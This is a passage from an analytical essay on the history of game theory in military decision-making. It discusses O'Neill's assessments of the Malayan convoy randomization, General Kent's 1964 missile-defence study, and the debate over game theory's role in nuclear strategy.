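The modeller also knows the result before choosing the battle, the options and the payoffs. If a game has a one-in-four chance of matching a battle by accident, an analyst who tries ten unrelated battles has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one match. Readers who see only the successful case cannot tell how many others the analyst tried. O'Neill notes that a model of a past event cannot be credited with predicting it, though it can help organize the account of each side's decisions.

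The Cuban missile crisis shows that several models can explain the same event. O'Neill lists analyses that use two-by-two tables, hypergame-style conflict analysis, Steven Brams's theory of moves and games of incomplete information. These models make different assumptions about what the leaders knew and how they reasoned, so fitting the outcome cannot show which assumptions are right.

A stronger test applies one model to many cases chosen in advance. O'Neill says that Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose took care to do something like this for alliances, testing their theory on relations among the European powers from 1871 to 1914. Adjusting a theory to fit decades of events is harder than adjusting it to fit one battle.

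### Randomizing by hand in Malaya

A case from Malaya provides more direct evidence that soldiers sometimes randomize. O'Neill describes a 1955 account by Beresford and Preston of daily skirmishes between insurgents and British road convoys. The insurgents could storm a convoy or snipe at it, and the British chose between defensive formations. Each day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade picked a hand to decide the formation.

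The situation suited a game model unusually well because the encounters were frequent and neither side knew the other's choice beforehand. It also fit Haywood's suggestion that mixed strategies, though harder to apply than the rest of the theory, might be useful to small military organizations.

Picking a hand gives even odds, which are exactly right for only some payoffs. The table shows made-up probabilities of a convoy getting through safely.

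| | Insurgents storm | Insurgents snipe |
|---|---|---|
| First formation | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second formation | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The best fixed choice is the first formation, which guarantees a chance of 0.50. Choosing at random with even odds guarantees 0.60, and the best odds, five to four in favour of the first formation, guarantee 0.63. Choosing with the piece of grass would therefore achieve three-quarters of the possible gain from randomising, without any calculation.

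The officers' behaviour supports the idea that people in a repeated guessing contest can discover randomization for themselves. It does not show that the insurgents also randomized, or that randomizing reduced convoy losses. Nor does it show that game theory changed a decision, since Beresford and Preston say the practice arose naturally.

### General Kent and the case against missile defence

The strongest claim that these models influenced policy concerns General Glenn Kent's secret 1964 Damage-Limitation Study, which examined how to make a nuclear war less destructive. One option was a vast anti-missile system. Kent's group used Prim-Read theory, the method for spreading interceptors over sites and incoming warheads, to estimate how well it would work. They concluded that the system would be expensive and that the Soviet Union could cancel its effect at lower cost by adding warheads.

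The Prim-Read formula shows how this can happen. If interceptors work half the time, the defender needs 6.9 of them at a site to make the attacker use five warheads per site destroyed, and 21.8 to make it use ten. The attacker can offset those 15 extra interceptors with five more warheads, so they are worth buying only if an interceptor costs less than about a third as much as a warhead. If interceptors worked nine times in ten, the defender would need only 4.5 more to offset the five extra warheads. These are not Kent's figures, but they show that whether extra defence is worth buying depends heavily on the reliability and price of the weapons.

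Kent's argument required only that Soviet planners be able and willing to build more warheads, not that they behave like players in equilibrium. The study is therefore a good example of a model that could improve a decision without closely describing an opponent's reasoning. However, it assumed that the attacker knew the defender's firing schedule. This assumption can only make a defence look worse, so it favoured Kent's conclusion.

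According to O'Neill, the study strengthened the case for banning large anti-missile systems, which the two powers did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. O'Neill says only that the study may have helped dampen the arms competition. This caution is reasonable, because the treaty came eight years after the study and both governments had other reasons to sign it.

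O'Neill also argues that there may be few such cases partly because of how institutions work. Kent had written on the mathematics of conflict, knew Thomas Schelling from Harvard and had a reputation for new ideas. When he reached an influential position, he could use the theory himself. Other useful models may have had no such officer to promote them.

### Advice that commanders did not take

Other claims of influence have less support. In 1968, Allentuck argued that the use of game theory in submarine warfare had been decisive in the Battle of the North Atlantic. O'Neill finds the evidence elaborate but indirect, and thinks later accounts of the wartime research count against the claim. David Blackwell did not complete the mathematics of the submarine-corridor model until 1954.

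Nuclear planners tried to include an opponent's best choices in the Arsenal Exchange Model, the computer program the US government used most to study nuclear war strategies. The task proved too complex. As of 1990, the user still had to choose the level of attack and the priority of targets, and the program then assigned the weapons.

In 1983, Weiss modelled a retaliatory force whose launch officers could change their targets according to which other missiles had survived. Weiss thought this would strengthen deterrence without adding weapons that could be used in a first strike. The proposal met resistance from the Strategic Air Command, which, O'Neill reports, generally did not give missile base commanders this kind of control.

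The US Army has also been slow to adopt Haywood's proposal. Cantwell found in 2003 that army doctrine still had no defined method for selecting a course of action. The decision process had grown from five steps in 1950 to seven, but the two new steps, receiving the mission and producing orders, did not affect the choice. Cantwell proposed a ten-step method for setting the payoffs and applied game theory to the 1914 Tannenberg campaign. This is another battle with a known result, so the example illustrates the method but does not show that officers who use it choose better.

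Officers can learn the theory in their training. *Game Theory and the Art of War Offers Military Professionals*, from West Point Press, presents a free book by Dean Dudley and Tony Martin as a practical framework for decisions under uncertainty. The economist Roger Myerson praises the book's use of military history. The effect of such teaching is hard to measure because it may influence how officers think without being visible in any particular order they give.

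### The dispute over nuclear strategy

Several historians and political scientists have credited game theory with a large role in American nuclear strategy. Lawrence Freedman wrote that, for a time, no strategist could be taken seriously without using matrices. Joseph Nye and Sean Lynn-Jones described deterrence theory and game theory as a unifying framework for studying East–West problems. Irving Louis Horowitz suggested that game theory became the "operational codebook" of the Kennedy administration. Fred Kaplan saw its influence in Albert Wohlstetter's warning that a sudden Soviet strike could destroy American bombers at their forward bases.

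O'Neill calls game theory's supposed influence on nuclear strategy a myth. Hedley Bull, who knew many of the civilian strategists, wrote in 1967 that most of them did not use game theory and could hardly have explained it. A 1971 survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a strategic research centre, estimated that its reports would fill twenty feet of shelves, but that the pages discussing any concept from game theory "could be counted on one hand". His estimate included classified reports, so secrecy cannot explain why the institute's reports contained so little game theory.

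Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare called Chicken in 1957, and Schelling and others took up the comparison. But O'Neill found that Anatol Rapoport first defined Chicken as a table of payoffs in 1965, after strategists had developed the main ideas of deterrence. These dates are also evidence against the part of Freedman's account that presents the game as a tool of the early analysts.

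The historians' case is stronger if influence means a style of thought, because strategists could have learned to treat war as a contest between calculating opponents without solving any games. According to *American Heritage*, a sense of mission and self-confidence at RAND gradually created a doctrine about nuclear weapons and a belief that RAND's way of thinking about them was the only legitimate one. Researchers there were developing game theory at the same time, and Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* combined simple games with arguments about nuclear strategy.

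O'Neill replies that considering the enemy's point of view is as old as warfare, so the fact that Wohlstetter did so is not a sign of game theory. This answers Kaplan's example well but is less effective against the broader claim of influence, because a theory can affect which questions people ask and what kind of answer they expect. The evidence is strong that strategists did not derive their main conclusions from game models, but it cannot rule out a less direct influence.

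### Criticisms and replies

Programs that approximate equilibria have beaten leading professionals at poker, and Cantwell reports that business has embraced game theory. One of Blackett's reasons for dismissing the theory, that investors and card players had not taken it up, therefore no longer holds. But success at poker does not settle whether the theory works for war, because poker has exact rules and payoffs, whereas a military modeller has to estimate both.

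Rapoport made the subtler criticism that the existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that abstract reasoning could solve nuclear dilemmas. He did not claim that strategists had derived their policies from game theory. An example from RAND shows why this expectation is dangerous. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, describes a simple game in which each side aims at either the other's weapons or its cities and other valued targets. Attacking the valued targets is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both sides are destroyed.

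Dalkey then changed the payoffs so that each side worries more about additional damage as its losses approach a catastrophic level. The new game has an equilibrium in which neither side suffers catastrophic damage. In a symmetrical example, each side directs 37.5 per cent of its force at the other's weapons. Dalkey warned that even these payoffs probably oversimplified national aims. The analysis could not establish whether nuclear war would destroy both sides, because the result depended on the payoffs assumed.

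The international relations scholar Stephen Walt accepted in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999) that formal models make arguments in security studies precise and consistent. He objected that the models had produced few original ideas and that formal theorists rarely tested them well. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow replied that consistency has to come first, because evidence cannot make up for a conclusion that does not follow from its assumptions. They were right, but a consistent argument can still be false, so the models still need better tests.

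Using mathematics to make killing more efficient also raises a moral objection. O'Neill adds that the effort may be pointless if the enemy can copy each improvement and leave both sides less secure. But analysis can restrain governments that would otherwise build every weapon that might prove useful. Kent's study is O'Neill's main example of this.

Many military analysts defend their models as a source of principles rather than exact predictions. One principle from Prim-Read theory is that a defender should never make the enemy prefer a defended target to an undefended one. Models of air war repeatedly suggest that the stronger side should divide its attack and the weaker side should concentrate at a randomly chosen point. O'Neill compares such principles to military doctrine, which also gives general guidance for situations that never repeat exactly.

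This defence is reasonable only if analysts also find out where each principle stops working. The advice to the weaker side held up in Chowdhury and colleagues' auction version, but in the lottery version it held neither in theory nor in the volunteers' play. The advice also fails for a system that one breach can destroy, where even a stronger attacker should concentrate. Paarporn and Marden say that practitioners can immediately use decades of results once they can express a real problem as a Blotto game, but the guarantees of those results apply only if the real problem has the same rules for winning as the game.

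Dalkey recommended treating the conclusions of military games as hypotheses and testing them in more detailed simulations. A simulation can show that a conclusion depends on a detail the game left out, but it cannot prove that the conclusion holds in war. Dalkey considered real battles too rare for a thorough test and field exercises too artificial and ambiguous. Researchers would also need about 385 exercises with a principle and 385 without it to have a good chance of detecting that it raises a commander's chance of winning an exercise from 50 to 60 per cent.
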